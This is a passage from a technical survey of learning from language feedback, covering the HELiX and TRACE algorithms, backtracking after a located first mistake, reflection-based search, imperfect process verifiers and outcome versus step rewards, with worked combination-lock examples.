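Xu and colleagues don't discuss this, but it hardly weakens their results. The proof of their main guarantee only compares surviving hypotheses with the true one, so it also works for a dimension in which η′ is always η\*. If hypotheses must agree exactly with earlier comments, this version of the dimension on the lock equals the largest possible number of failures for each kind of feedback. The ordinary eluder dimension has a similar variant. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) fixes one of the two functions as the true one and notes that the resulting dimension is never larger than the original and is sufficient for all the original's known applications.

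### The HELiX algorithm

Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret depends on the dimension. They call it HELiX, for "Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration". After each comment it does the following:

1. It keeps every hypothesis whose average loss so far is within a small margin of the lowest average loss.
2. It checks whether a single action is the best one under all the surviving hypotheses, and takes that action if there is one.
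3. If there isn't, it looks for the highest reward that any surviving hypothesis assigns to any action, and takes that action.

The last step is a standard way of exploring. If the optimistic hypothesis is right, the learner gets the high reward, and if it is wrong, the comment often helps to eliminate it. On the lock, every remaining combination would earn a reward of 1 if it were correct, so the learner proposes any one that fits all the feedback. With exact feedback and no margin for error, HELiX is the same as the learner in the previous section, which fails at most 45 times when it receives only the position of the first mistake.

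The general guarantee has to cover noisy comments and is much weaker. Over T attempts, the regret is at most of the order

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is the covering number, which is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. It shrinks slowly, though, and halving it takes about sixteen times as many attempts.

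The exponent ¾ comes from the margin in step 1. If we know only that the verifier's loss lies between 0 and 1, chance alone can raise the true hypothesis's total loss above the lowest total by an amount of order √T. HELiX needs a margin that large to avoid discarding the true hypothesis, so it also keeps wrong hypotheses for longer. When the loss is the squared error of a reward estimated from the comment, and the noise is well behaved, a nearly constant margin is enough and the regret falls to order √T.

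The covering number matters even when the dimension is tiny. The lock has k^L combinations, all of which the verifier can tell apart, so log N is L log k, or about 11.5 for our example with natural logarithms. The learner can't lose more than 1 per attempt, so the guarantee is informative only once it drops below T, which happens when T exceeds d² log N. Even if we ignore the constants, this takes about 12 attempts with demonstrations, 290 with corrections, 23,000 with first-mistake feedback and over 100 billion with outcome feedback. The guarantee for demonstrations therefore depends on more than the O(1) in the table, because its threshold is L log k, which rises with the length of the chain. On the actual lock, though, a learner fails only once before it sees the demonstration. The guarantee ranks the kinds of feedback correctly but is little help in predicting how many attempts a learner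 will need.

### Comparison with learning from reward

A learner with rich comments could ignore the detail and use only whether the attempt was good, so we would expect rich feedback to be no harder to learn from than reward. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this. They call feedback discriminative if the verifier can detect any difference in reward. Formally, there must be a constant C such that, when η is true, (r_η(a) − r_η′(a))² is at most C times the excess loss of η′ on the comment about a. If feedback is discriminative and we multiply the losses by C, the transfer eluder dimension is never larger than the eluder dimension of the rewards.

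The proof uses the fact that two hypotheses that are close on the earlier comments must also be close on the earlier rewards. Every sequence of actions that is independent under the comments is therefore also independent under the rewards. First-mistake feedback on the lock satisfies the condition with C = L², because the smallest disagreement about the position has a loss of 1/L².

Some useful feedback isn't discriminative. A comment that one attempt is better than another may reveal little about the reward of either. Xu and colleagues use an extreme case to show that a problem with a large dimension can still be easy. Suppose every comment names a best action, while the rewards of the other actions could be anything. The comments never reveal those other rewards, so the dimension is unbounded. But after one comment, all the remaining hypotheses agree on a best action, so HELiX stops exploring.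 Demonstrations on the lock do reveal every reward, because only one chain is correct and all the others earn 0.

The dimension is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of learning, and finding one remains an open problem, according to Xu and colleagues. Without a lower bound, their table can't establish an exponential advantage by itself. It shows that learning from first-mistake feedback is efficient, and the simple count in the previous section shows that learning from outcome feedback is inefficient.

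### When the verifier is biased

Xu and colleagues find that if the true hypothesis's expected loss can exceed the minimum by up to Δ, the regret bound gains a term proportional to T, with a coefficient of order √Δ. Unlike random errors that cancel out over time, a bias keeps reducing reward however long the learner continues.

Even a fairly good teacher can introduce a small bias. Suppose the first mistake in a five-line attempt is in line 5, and the teacher reports "line 5" 80% of the time and "line 1" the other 20%. With the squared loss from the proof above, the true hypothesis has an expected loss of 0.2 × 16 = 3.2. A hypothesis that puts the first mistake in line 4 has a lower expected loss, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, so it ranks above the truth. After division by L² = 25, the gap is 0.024, and its square root is about 0.15. If no other attempt has a larger gap, the bound allows a permanent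 loss of that order on every attempt. Whether the feedback is biased also depends on the verifier. With a verifier that assigned a loss of 1 to any wrong position, however near, the truth would rank first.

If the learner's reward estimates can be off by up to δ, the bound rises by about 2δ per attempt.

### Battleship and Minesweeper

No program could list every hypothesis about a realistic problem, so Xu and colleagues test an approximation of HELiX built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a language model from 2024. At each turn, the model writes three hypotheses that fit the history, with a good action for each, and then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action scores highest under all three, the program takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest single score under any hypothesis. The program has no separate verifier, so it relies on the model to write only hypotheses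 that fit the feedback.

The tests used two games, each with a limit of 20 turns. In Battleship, the player fires at one cell per turn to find three hidden ships and gets hits, misses and a map as feedback. In Minesweeper, the player uncovers cells and learns how many mines are next to each. The main baseline was the same model writing one line of thought and one action per turn. HELiX collected more reward in both games, by a wide margin in Minesweeper. It also did better than a version without the agreement check. The results appear only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to estimate.

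HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the baseline (4.02 times in Battleship and 3.73 in Minesweeper), and some of its advantage may come from this extra computation. Xu and colleagues annotated ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the three candidates at about 96% of the turns. Some of the other candidates were worse, such as one in a printed trace that involved a two-cell ship, although the paper describes only ships of three, four and five cells. The model gave the matching shot a perfect score of 1.0, because it was prompted to score only how well each action suited the hypothesis. An optimistic rule that takes the highest score in the grid is vulnerable to this kind of error.

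The experiments test only the algorithm, not the table. Each game uses one kind of feedback throughout, so the experiments can't show whether more detailed feedback reduces the number of attempts. Each action is also a single cell rather than a chain of dependent steps.

### Building up the answer one requirement at a time

HELiX works with complete hypotheses, and even a five-dial lock has 100,000 of those. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) proposes a learner that builds a description of the answer piece by piece. The paper assumes that the user has a few fixed requirements, such as "a TV show", "from the 80s" and "about sport", that these all appear on a finite list of candidates, and that every best answer meets all of them.

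The TRACE algorithm starts with an empty set of requirements. It provisionally adds one candidate and produces answers that satisfy the enlarged set (up to 15 answers by default). If a comment contradicts the set, TRACE drops the candidate immediately. If no comment does, TRACE keeps the candidate permanently and moves on to another.

In the falsification version, the learner can tell only whether a comment contradicts the requirements under test, so it must draw candidates at random. Li and colleagues prove that it needs to test a number of candidates proportional to the length of the list, up to logarithmic factors. In the identification version, the learner can sometimes also read a missing requirement directly from a comment, and it tests such candidates first. The number of tests is then proportional to the number of true requirements divided by p, the probability that an informative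 comment yields a missing one. In both versions, each test needs more answers if bad candidates rarely lead to a contradiction.

A version of Mastermind shows how this relates to the lock. With L positions and k colours, the list contains kL candidates ("position 2 is red" and so on), of which L are true. The two bounds are of order kL and L/p, much like the counts for first-mistake feedback and corrections. But the feedback marks each position separately, so the learner can work them out in any order. The result doesn't depend on steps that build on each other, so it supports the general idea more than its application to reasoning.

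Both theorems assume that comments never contradict a set of requirements that still allows a best answer. The identification theorem also assumes that every requirement the learner reads from a comment is genuine, and that every wrong candidate on the list is incompatible with the true requirements. The last condition is hard to meet. If a user wants a comedy and doesn't care about its age, "from the 90s" is a wrong candidate, but it is compatible with the true requirement. In the film-recommendation experiments, four of the hundred simulated users had only one requirement, so the theorem can't apply to them.

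Li and colleagues measured the effect of a longer list in Mastermind with three positions. As they raised the number of colours from 3 to 20, the average number of candidates tested rose from 9.1 to 50.8 in the falsification version and from 3.9 to 18.1 in the identification version. The falsification version's success rate fell from 100% to 74%, while the identification version almost always succeeded. The increase in the identification version is consistent with the theorem if p falls as colours are added, which is likely because a position's colour is marked as exactly right only when the learner has played it.

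For film recommendations, every method could propose the same number of lists. The identification version satisfied 73% of users within 20 lists and 86% within 60. The best results from prompting Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with the same decoded feedback were 42% and 48%. However, TRACE did not use a language model in this test. It filtered a catalogue and interpreted the templated comments with fixed rules. Switching to a language model to detect contradictions in the falsification version reduced the share of runs in which any proposed list satisfied the user from 57% to 21%.

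TRACE repeats its tests to guard against misread comments. In one run that Li and colleagues print, the first comment named all three of the user's requirements, yet TRACE spent another 45 rounds confirming them, mostly by receiving the same comment again. A learner that accepted the first comment could have finished on its second attempt. The repeated tests are worthwhile when the learner often misreads requirements. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the extracted requirements with wrong ones but kept the detection of contradictions reliable, TRACE still satisfied 60% of users, while a learner that accepted every extracted requirement without testing it satisfied 8%.

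Knowing the requirements doesn't always lead to a good answer. On 50 travel-planning problems, TRACE found all the stated requirements in 84% of cases when Qwen3-4B wrote the plans and 86% when the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. The final plan passed every check in 16% of cases with Qwen3-4B and 90% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The regret bound for HELiX doesn't account for the difficulty of turning known requirements into a good plan, because it assumes that the learner can always find the best action under any hypothesis.

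## When a language model guesses and the located mistake may be wrong

The learner at the lock had no reason to prefer one digit to another, but a language model usually gives one next step a higher probability than the others. The model's success therefore depends mainly on the chance p that the step it writes is right, and much less on how many other steps it could have written. Suppose for now that p is the same at every position, only one chain of steps is right, and the model doesn't learn from its failures.

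### Resuming from the last right step

Let p = 1/2 and L = 20. An attempt written from scratch succeeds only if all 20 steps are right, which has probability (1/2)^20. The first success therefore takes 2^20 = 1,048,576 attempts on average.

First-mistake feedback lets the model keep the steps before the mistake and rewrite only the rest. If each step is right with probability p, the model writes 1/p steps on average at each position until it gets one right, and all but the last are failures. That makes (1 − p)/p failures per position, or one when p = 1/2. With twenty positions, the model then fails 20 times on average before it succeeds, so it needs 21 attempts on average.

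In general, if a solution has L steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it needs an average of p^(−L) attempts when it starts from scratch each time and L(1 − p)/p + 1 when it resumes from the located mistake. The number of candidates k appears in neither formula. For the fifty-line solution, with each line right nine times in ten, the averages are 194 and 6.6. Resumption also shortens the attempts. In the twenty-step example, the model writes about 230 steps in total, compared with 21 million if it writes out every independent attempt in full.

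### The Diligent Learner

In *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025) built on this principle the Diligent Learner, a learning method that backtracks whenever a validator rejects its partial chain. They prove that it learns efficiently from worked solutions under two assumptions, which they call mild and realistic, and that several existing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, do not.

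*Search, Fail, Recover* states the assumptions. Given a correct partial chain, the model must write a correct next step with at least some fixed probability. After a failure, it must learn to return to the longest partial chain that can still lead to a solution.

The return point matters because a validator may detect a failure long after its cause. Suppose step 3 is wrong, the validator rejects the attempt only at step 20, and each position has two candidates. A learner that always goes back a single step has to try all 2^17 = 131,072 combinations of steps 4 through 20 before it reconsiders step 3. Going back to the beginning would discard two correct steps. The second assumption is therefore in effect first-mistake feedback that the model has learned to give itself, and whether the assumption is mild depends on how well models can locate their own first mistake.

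*Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) provides some evidence on the first assumption. It measured p, the chance of a right next step, on a task in which models reconstruct a logical circuit and every step is harder than the last. For small models, p fell faster than linearly as the chain grew longer, while frontier models partly avoided this decline. A falling p can undo the benefit of resuming. If p started at 1/2 and halved at each step, the twentieth step alone would take about a million tries.

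### Failures that stay in the context

The Diligent Learner deletes a failed branch before it continues. Current reasoning models usually keep their failed attempts in the context, the text they can see while they write. Wolf and colleagues ask when keeping failed attempts works as well as deleting them.

In their theory, the base model supplies a prior, which gives every chain a probability before any feedback. A chain's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities. After each failed attempt, the model reflects by rereading the attempt and naming one step as wrong. Each reflection multiplies the relative odds of writing the named step after the same opening by e^(−η). With η = 0.5, as in their simulations, a wrong step that starts at a probability of 50% falls to 38% after one penalty and 27% after two.

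Bayes' theorem justifies the rule. If a reflection is right 90% of the time when it calls a step wrong, and its errors are independent, a rational reader should divide the odds of that step by nine for each such reflection. Wolf and colleagues prove that this is the best way to extend a series of attempts in an idealised version of reinforcement learning, though they don't claim to model real training.

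They need three main assumptions:

- **Local support.** The Diligent Learner's first assumption holds, with γ as the minimum probability of a right next step.
- **Reflection.** Once the same first mistake has occurred in m failed attempts, reflection names it with probability at least q. When reflection misses it, it names a later wrong step in the same attempt.
- **Restart.** A new attempt begins from nothing or from a partial chain in the context, but never from one that contains a step already named as wrong.

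If there is one right chain, the model then finds it with probability at least 1 − δ within a number of attempts of the order

Lkm + (Lk/(qη)) · log(1/γ) + (1/q²) · log(1/δ),

apart from logarithmic factors.

There are at most Lk possible first mistakes, as on the lock. The first term reflects that each of these mistakes may have to occur m times before reflection can identify it. The second reflects that each needs a number of penalties proportional to log(1/γ)/η before it becomes rarer than the right step, and that only a fraction q of reflections penalise the actual mistake. The last term allows for an unlucky run of reflections. Once the model has penalised every possible first mistake heavily enough, it is very unlikely to fail again, because every failure starts with one of them.

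This argument also applies to a model that rewrites every attempt from the first line instead of resuming, because the penalties make it likely to write the right opening.

The dependence on log(1/γ) is a large improvement on the simple resuming learner, which needs about 1/p tries per step. Suppose a model gives the right step a one-in-a-million chance and divides the rest equally among nine wrong steps. Without penalties, it needs a million tries on average. With η = 0.5 and perfect reflection, about 28 penalties on each wrong step, or 250 altogether, bring the right step to even odds. Wolf and colleagues describe the cost of a single step as of order log(1/γ), which leaves out the number of wrong steps that need penalties.

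The theorem is a worst-case guarantee with loose constants. For 20 steps with two equally likely candidates each, perfect reflection and η = 0.5, the formula in the proof guarantees a 95% probability of success within about 2,600 attempts. That is many more than the 21 attempts the resuming learner needs on average, but still far below the three million independent attempts needed for the same confidence.

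The bound grows in proportion to the number of right chains, so extra solutions weaken it. This is because a model that keeps starting afresh may spread its attempts over several right openings and have to learn from separate mistakes in each. The number of right chains can be enormous in practice, since a proof with ten independent lemmas has more than three million possible orders. For such problems the bound is too loose to be of much use, unless the analysis treats different orders of the same steps as one chain.

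Wolf and colleagues also prove that a model can learn this search behaviour by imitation. If its average log loss on transcripts of an efficient search is small enough, it succeeds nearly as often as that search. As stated, the condition is almost impossible to meet, because the transcripts contain random choices that no model can predict, and these raise the log loss. The proof still works if the condition limits only the avoidable part of the loss.

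### Naming a step too late or too early

The reflection assumption requires reflection to flag the first mistake reasonably often, though not every time. Wolf and colleagues show how slow learning can be without it. Suppose reflection flags only steps in the second half of the chain until it has eliminated every wrong step there, and every wrong opening in the first half has at least two continuations. A wrong first step then has at least 2^(L/2) late steps beneath it. Each failure eliminates at most one of them, because the penalty applies only to the flagged step. The chance of a right first step therefore doesn't improve for 2^(L/2) rounds, or 1,024 rounds when L = 20.

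The paper summarises this as no asymptotic benefit over independent attempts, which is a stronger claim than the proposition. Suppose there are L = 20 steps, with two equally likely candidates at each. Reflection is exact in the second half, and the penalty is strong enough to rule out any candidate it names. The model gets the first ten steps right by chance once in 1,024 attempts, and it needs six such attempts on average to learn the last ten. The total is about 6,100 attempts, which is still exponential in L but far fewer than the roughly one million that independent attempts would take.

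The difference between late and early errors is easiest to see with the simple resuming learner, which keeps everything before the named step. The averages below assume the feedback is always off by the same number of steps, or by as many as possible when the start of the chain limits the error.

| Step that the feedback names | Average attempts (p = 1/2, L = 20) |
|---|---|
| The first mistake | 21 |
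| One step too early | 211 |
| Two steps too early | 46,346 |
| One step too late | No limit: the learner can get stuck for ever |
| None (independent attempts) | 1,048,576 |

If the feedback places the mistake one step too late, the learner keeps the mistake and builds every later attempt on it. Feedback that places it too early makes the learner discard some correct steps, but the learner can still succeed from the steps it keeps.

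Feedback that names a step before the actual mistake can still greatly increase the number of attempts. When the feedback is always one step too early, each right step moves the learner forward by one and each mistake moves it back by one. With p = 1/2, this is an unbiased random walk, so the number of attempts grows with L². When the feedback is always two steps too early, the learner moves backward on average, and the number grows exponentially. The effect is much smaller for a better model. At p = 0.9, feedback that is always two steps too early raises the average only from 3.2 attempts to about 3.8.

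Wolf and colleagues get a milder result for early errors because they limit how often these errors occur. If reflection wrongly marks each correct step as the mistake at most d times, the factor log(1/γ) in their bound becomes log(1/γ) + d, since the wrong alternatives need extra penalties to offset those given to the correct step. The bound grows linearly with d, so the search stays efficient as long as d grows only polynomially with L.

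For late errors, the analysis assumes that reflection points to a step at most Δ places after the first mistake. The middle term of the bound then grows by a factor of 1 + k + k² + … + k^Δ, where k is the number of candidates per step. With ten candidates and a delay of up to three steps, that factor is 1,111. This larger bound also assumes that reflection moves up to the true mistake once it has dealt with all the steps below. The learner leaves the wrong branch only after exhausting the steps that the late feedback can point to.

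In Wolf and colleagues' simulations on random trees with three branches per step, the number of attempts needed grew exponentially with tree depth under independent sampling, but much more slowly when the first mistake was penalized. Growth became exponential again when they delayed the feedback to the second half of the chain.

### Praise for a wrong step

Reflection could also encourage steps that look right. Wolf and colleagues prove that if doing so makes a wrong step more likely after a correct start, a correct solution becomes less likely. They conclude that eliminating bad reasoning is more robust than reinforcing good reasoning.

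The proposition doesn't establish that comparison, because blaming a right step also makes that step less likely. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidates, one of them right, and each comment multiplies or divides the odds of the step it addresses by nine. Praising a wrong step lowers the chance of the right one from 10% to 5.6%, while blaming the right step lowers it to 1.2%. Accurate praise also helps more than accurate blame, since praising the right step raises its chance to 50%, while blaming one wrong step raises it only to about 11%. A correction has the same advantage over feedback that only locates the mistake.

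The case for criticism must therefore be that models are better at it. Wolf and colleagues argue that a model can't confirm that a step is right without solving the problem. That seems plausible, but they define a step as wrong only if no correct chain continues from it, and that can also be hard to establish.

### Measurements on competition problems

Wolf and colleagues looked for this kind of search in two real reasoning models, small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The models wrote solutions of up to 16,000 tokens to problems from AIME 2025, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The researchers cut each solution about every thousand tokens. At each cut, they had the model give its final answer immediately, 100 times. The share of correct answers estimates how close the model is to a solution at that point.

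In solutions that ended with a right answer, the share generally climbed towards 100%, with some reversals. In failed solutions, it fluctuated but stayed low. The researchers also compared the shares before and after self-corrections, which they located by words such as "Wait". Most changed the share little, some made a right answer less likely, and a few made it much more likely.

In a variant with explicit rounds, the model answered and was prompted to reflect, and then its share of correct answers was measured again from 20 samples. On some problems the share rose from zero to nearly all within a few rounds, while on others it stayed the same or fell.

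These results are compatible with the theory but don't test it very hard. Sorting solutions by their outcome already guarantees much of the contrast, since a solution that ends well must have a high share near its end. And a sudden jump after "Wait" could come from finding the first mistake or simply from more thinking, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge for the explicit rounds. (They tested the ability to locate mistakes separately, on arithmetic and equations with planted errors.)

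Their data on loops are more directly relevant to the assumptions. In a loop, the model repeatedly resumes from an opening that it has already rejected, which the restart assumption rules out. They measured how many of the failed AIME solutions contained a loop under greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable token, and under nucleus sampling, where it draws at random from the more probable tokens.

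| Distilled model | Loops, greedy decoding | Loops, nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion parameters | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion parameters | 44% | 28% |

Many failures therefore happened where the theorem's conditions did not hold. Loops became rarer as models got larger, so a much larger model may come closer to meeting those conditions, but these three models are too small and too similar to show whether this is true.

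### Small errors in a verifier

The feedback discussed so far identifies the step where a mistake occurs. Many systems instead use a process verifier, a program that scores partial chains of reasoning, much like a process reward model. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the verifier's scores are slightly wrong.

The ideal score of a partial chain is its value. If finished chains are either right or wrong, this is the probability that the base model would complete the partial chain correctly. With the exact values, a program could write a chain from left to right, choosing each step with probability proportional to the step's probability under the base model times the value of the extended chain. It would never have to undo a step, and it would produce each right chain with probability proportional to that chain's probability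 under the base model.

The advantage over judging only complete chains is the same as in the example with p = 1/2. Rohatgi and colleagues measure it by comparing the desired probabilities with the base model's. The desired probability of a right step is twice the base model's at each position, so the desired probability of a completely right chain is 2^20 times the base model's. The amount of computation depends on the per-step ratio for the left-to-right method and on the whole-chain ratio for the method that rejects complete chains.

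A simple example with strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* shows how errors accumulate. A string is right if it contains no *c*. The verifier overrates any right partial string ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε, but is otherwise accurate. With ε = 0.1, the program writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over a hundred letters, this makes the string consisting only of *a*'s appear about 105 times as often as it should. For strings of length L, the distortion grows in proportion to ε√L until the output distribution is badly wrong.

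Every string in this example is still correct, so someone who needs only one solution loses nothing. The other example does reduce the reward. In it, a program writes zeros and ones, gets a higher reward for ones, and should write a one about 73% of the time. The verifier always gives the value from one step earlier, so its score doesn't reflect the newest digit. If the program only moves forward, it chooses digits at random and writes ones half the time.

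The late score still contains useful information, since it reveals whether the previous digit was good. Their algorithm, VGB, uses this by sometimes deleting the last step. At each point it does the following:

1. It gives each possible next step a weight equal to the base model's probability times the verifier's score for the longer chain.
2. It gives the option of going back one step a weight equal to the score of the current chain.
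3. With probability 1/2 it stays where it is, and otherwise it moves at random according to the weights.

In the example with the delayed verifier, VGB goes back on about 65% of its moves if the last digit was a zero and 41% if it was a one. Bad digits therefore tend to disappear even though the verifier never judges a digit in time.

With exact scores, half of VGB's moves go back up the tree, because the value of a partial chain is the average value of its continuations. VGB therefore walks randomly up and down the tree, much like the learner whose feedback is always one step too early, so it is slow even with a perfect verifier.

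If every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and the final check is exact, a run of about L²(1 + ε)⁴ steps is enough to sample correct chains in almost the right proportions. A run often stops at an unfinished chain, so VGB may need about L runs, for a total of order L³ steps. A small change to the walk reduces this total to order L². These figures leave out logarithmic factors and the computation needed to choose among candidates at each step. Even large errors don't multiply along the chain. With a verifier that is wrong by a factor of two, a run needs at most 16 times as many steps as with a perfect one, however long the chain is.

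However, the guarantee does not apply if the verifier misses a fatal mistake, which is the case that matters for first-mistake feedback. When chains are simply right or wrong, a partial chain with no right completion has a value of zero. The theorem requires the verifier's score to be within a fixed factor of the true value, so the score must also be zero. The verifier can still misjudge how promising other partial chains are, within that factor.

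Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a result for verifiers whose errors are small only on average over the right chains. The algorithm takes on the order of L⁵ steps and guarantees only that most right chains keep a reasonable share of their proper probability. They also show that no efficient algorithm can succeed under some weaker and more natural conditions, such as a small average additive error.

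The experiments used small models and mainly measured how closely the output matched the desired distribution. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB came closer to the right distribution of lengths than left-to-right sampling did, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The two methods produced about equally varied test cases. On an artificial task where the verifier could evaluate some positions only later, VGB also found right answers in less time. In most of the other experiments, VGB needed extra computation to achieve its benefits.

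### When parallel sampling wins

All of this favours backtracking over starting again, at least if we count attempts. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared the two using the same amount of compute and got mixed results.

The experiments used small models trained from scratch on two puzzles. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In Sudoku, the player fills a grid of 81 cells, and the hard puzzles used in the experiments start with about 20 cells filled in. For each puzzle, one model learned from complete records of depth-first search, including dead ends, and then searched the same way within a single long text. A second model learned only from correct solutions and produced many independent attempts. An exact checker counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt was correct.

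On CountDown, the independent attempts won at every computing budget. On Sudoku, the searching model won.

The depth of the puzzles explains at least part of this. A CountDown solution has three steps, while a hard Sudoku has around 60 empty cells. With p = 1/2, a three-step chain takes eight independent attempts on average and four with resumption, so resumption saves little. For 60 steps, the averages are about 10^18 and 61. A long search also takes more computation per token, because a language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Putting 21 equally long attempts in one text requires about 21 times as many comparisons as putting them in 21 separate texts.

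Qin and colleagues tested the effect of depth by changing the puzzles. When they joined two CountDown problems so that the player had to solve one before the other, the advantage of independent attempts shrank or reversed. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the searching model's advantage shrank at 38 million parameters, but the results at 17 million were unclear.

The CountDown result partly reflects the particular search procedure and how the model learned it, as well as depth. The depth-first search that produced the training records solved only 57% of the puzzles, and the model that imitated it had the same limits. Making that model larger didn't help, whereas the model trained on solutions kept improving with size. The search records were also wordy. When the researchers removed one intermediate step from them, so that the model had to work it out without writing it down,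 the number of solved puzzles rose from 102 to 124 out of 200, and the model did about as well as independent sampling.

Results from further training support this. Qin and colleagues continued training the CountDown models on the same puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and rewarded them only for correct final answers. The searching model then solved nearly 70% of new puzzles, more than the search it had copied, and its pattern of mistakes became less like that search's. The other model's success rate on first attempts rose sharply, to just over 40%, but its attempts became so alike that extra attempts no longer helped much.

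## When right-or-wrong labels on whole solutions are enough

Qin and colleagues rewarded their CountDown models only for correct final answers, and the models still improved a great deal. On the lock, a learner gets almost no information from such a reward until it happens to find the combination. Jia and colleagues prove that labels on whole solutions can be nearly as useful as labels on every step, and later papers sharpen or limit that result. These theorems assume that the learner's data contains the steps of a good solution often enough and that the reward is a sum of separate rewards for the steps. The lock can meet either assumption, depending on how we describe it, but not both, so the theorems don't contradict the exponential count for the lock.

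### What coverage measures

Suppose that an earlier policy μ wrote a set of recorded attempts, and that we want to learn a better policy π from them. A state s is whatever the policy takes into account when it chooses the next step a. Let d^π(s, a) be the probability that π reaches state s and then takes step a, and d^μ(s, a) the same probability for μ. The step coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them, over all positions, states and steps:

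C(π) = max d^π(s, a) / d^μ(s, a).

If C(π) is 10, nothing π does is more than ten times rarer in the recordings than under π, so a small coefficient means good coverage. The chain coverage coefficient compares the probabilities of complete chains instead. It is never smaller than the step coefficient and can be exponentially larger, because many different chains can pass through the same state.

For the lock, let π always write the hidden chain while μ picks every digit at random. Since μ writes the hidden chain with probability k^(−L), the chain coefficient is k^L, or 100,000 for five dials with ten digits each. The step coefficient depends on what we count as a state. If the state is only which dial we are on, μ takes the right step one time in ten, and the coefficient is k = 10. If the state includes all the digits so far, the last state and step make up the whole chain, and the coefficient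 is again 100,000.

The larger number, chain coverage, applies to written reasoning because each line depends on the text before it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage essentially reduces to chain coverage for a language model that adds tokens to a text.

In that case, a target policy that writes only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as μ, has a coefficient of 1 divided by μ's success rate. This is also the average number of independent attempts μ needs to reach its first correct solution. If μ solves a problem once in twenty attempts, the coefficient is 20. For the fifty-line solution with each line right nine times in ten, it is 194. Good coverage therefore means that plain sampling already finds correct solutions at a tolerable rate.

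Poor coverage hurts step-level feedback too, if the learner can't make new attempts. Suppose a lock has 20 dials with two candidates each, and the learner receives recordings of random attempts. A first-mistake label gives information about the last dial only if the first 19 are right, which happens on average once in 524,288 recordings. A completely right recording turns up once in 1,048,576, so knowing the position of the mistake only cuts the number of recordings needed by about half. The exponential reductions in the earlier sections came from a learner that used each comment to choose its next attempt.

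### Turning totals into step rewards

Jia and colleagues assume that each recorded attempt comes with a total reward R, which is the sum of hidden step rewards. Their method recovers the step rewards in four stages:

1. Split the recordings into two halves.
2. On the first half, choose the candidate reward function whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals, measured by squared error.
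3. Use this function to fill in the step rewards in the second half.
4. Give the completed recordings to any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

If totals lie between 0 and 1, the fitted function misjudges the expected total of a policy π by at most the order of

L^(3/2) · √(C(π) · log(N/δ) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of recordings and N the number of candidate reward functions. The recordings needed for an error of ε therefore grow in proportion to L³C(π)/ε², apart from the logarithm.

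If a lock gave one point for each correct dial, it would be easy to work out the combination from random attempts and their total scores. In 1,000 random attempts on five dials, each digit appears about 100 times at each position. Attempts with the right digit on dial 3 score one point higher on average than the others, while chance variation on the other four dials shifts an average over 100 attempts by only about 0.06 points. Comparing the average scores for each digit at each position would therefore identify the whole combination. On the ordinary lock, which opens only when all five dials are right, the same 1,000 attempts have a 1% chance of including a success.

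Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel, though. A function that overrates step 2 by 0.3 and underrates step 4 by 0.3 still matches every total. Jia and colleagues' main lemma shows why this does little harm. Suppose many recordings pass through the same state after step 3. What follows depends only on that state, so the recordings combine various openings with various endings. If the function overrated only some of the openings, an ending whose error corrected the totals for those would make the totals for the others wrong. Any remaining errors must therefore be nearly the same for all openings into a state and opposite for all endings out of it, so they also cancel for a new policy. As a result, the learner needs more recordings when individual steps are rare in them, but not when only the combinations of steps are rare.

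The argument works only if many chains share states. When the state is the entire text so far, only one opening leads to each state, so there are no different openings to mix.

Filling in the rewards with a single fitted function also requires data with good coverage of every policy the learner might choose, because it may choose one whose reward the function overestimates. Jia and colleagues show that a learner that fits a separate pessimistic reward function for each policy needs good coverage of only the best policy.

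Jia and colleagues also analyse a conversion that works without recorded totals, for a learner that can start new attempts from the middle of a chain. The advantage of a step is the change it makes to the expected final reward when some fixed policy writes the rest. They prove that rewarding each step with its advantage leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever fixed policy we use. Rewarding each step with the expected final reward itself can change which policy is best.

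For example, suppose that every continuation of step A earns 0.9, while step B has one continuation that earns 1 and one that earns 0. The fixed policy makes both choices at random, so its expected reward is 0.7 at the start, 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B. The best solution is B followed by the good continuation. Adding up expected rewards gives 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for A and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for this solution, so the learner would choose A. Adding up advantages gives 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for A and −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 for the best solution, which correctly ranks it higher. The advantages along any solution add up to its final reward minus 0.7, the expected reward at the start.

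Estimating advantages is practical only if the fixed policy succeeds fairly often. On the five-dial lock, choosing the right first digit raises a random policy's success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A learner would need tens of thousands of attempts to detect this difference.

### The exact price of summed rewards

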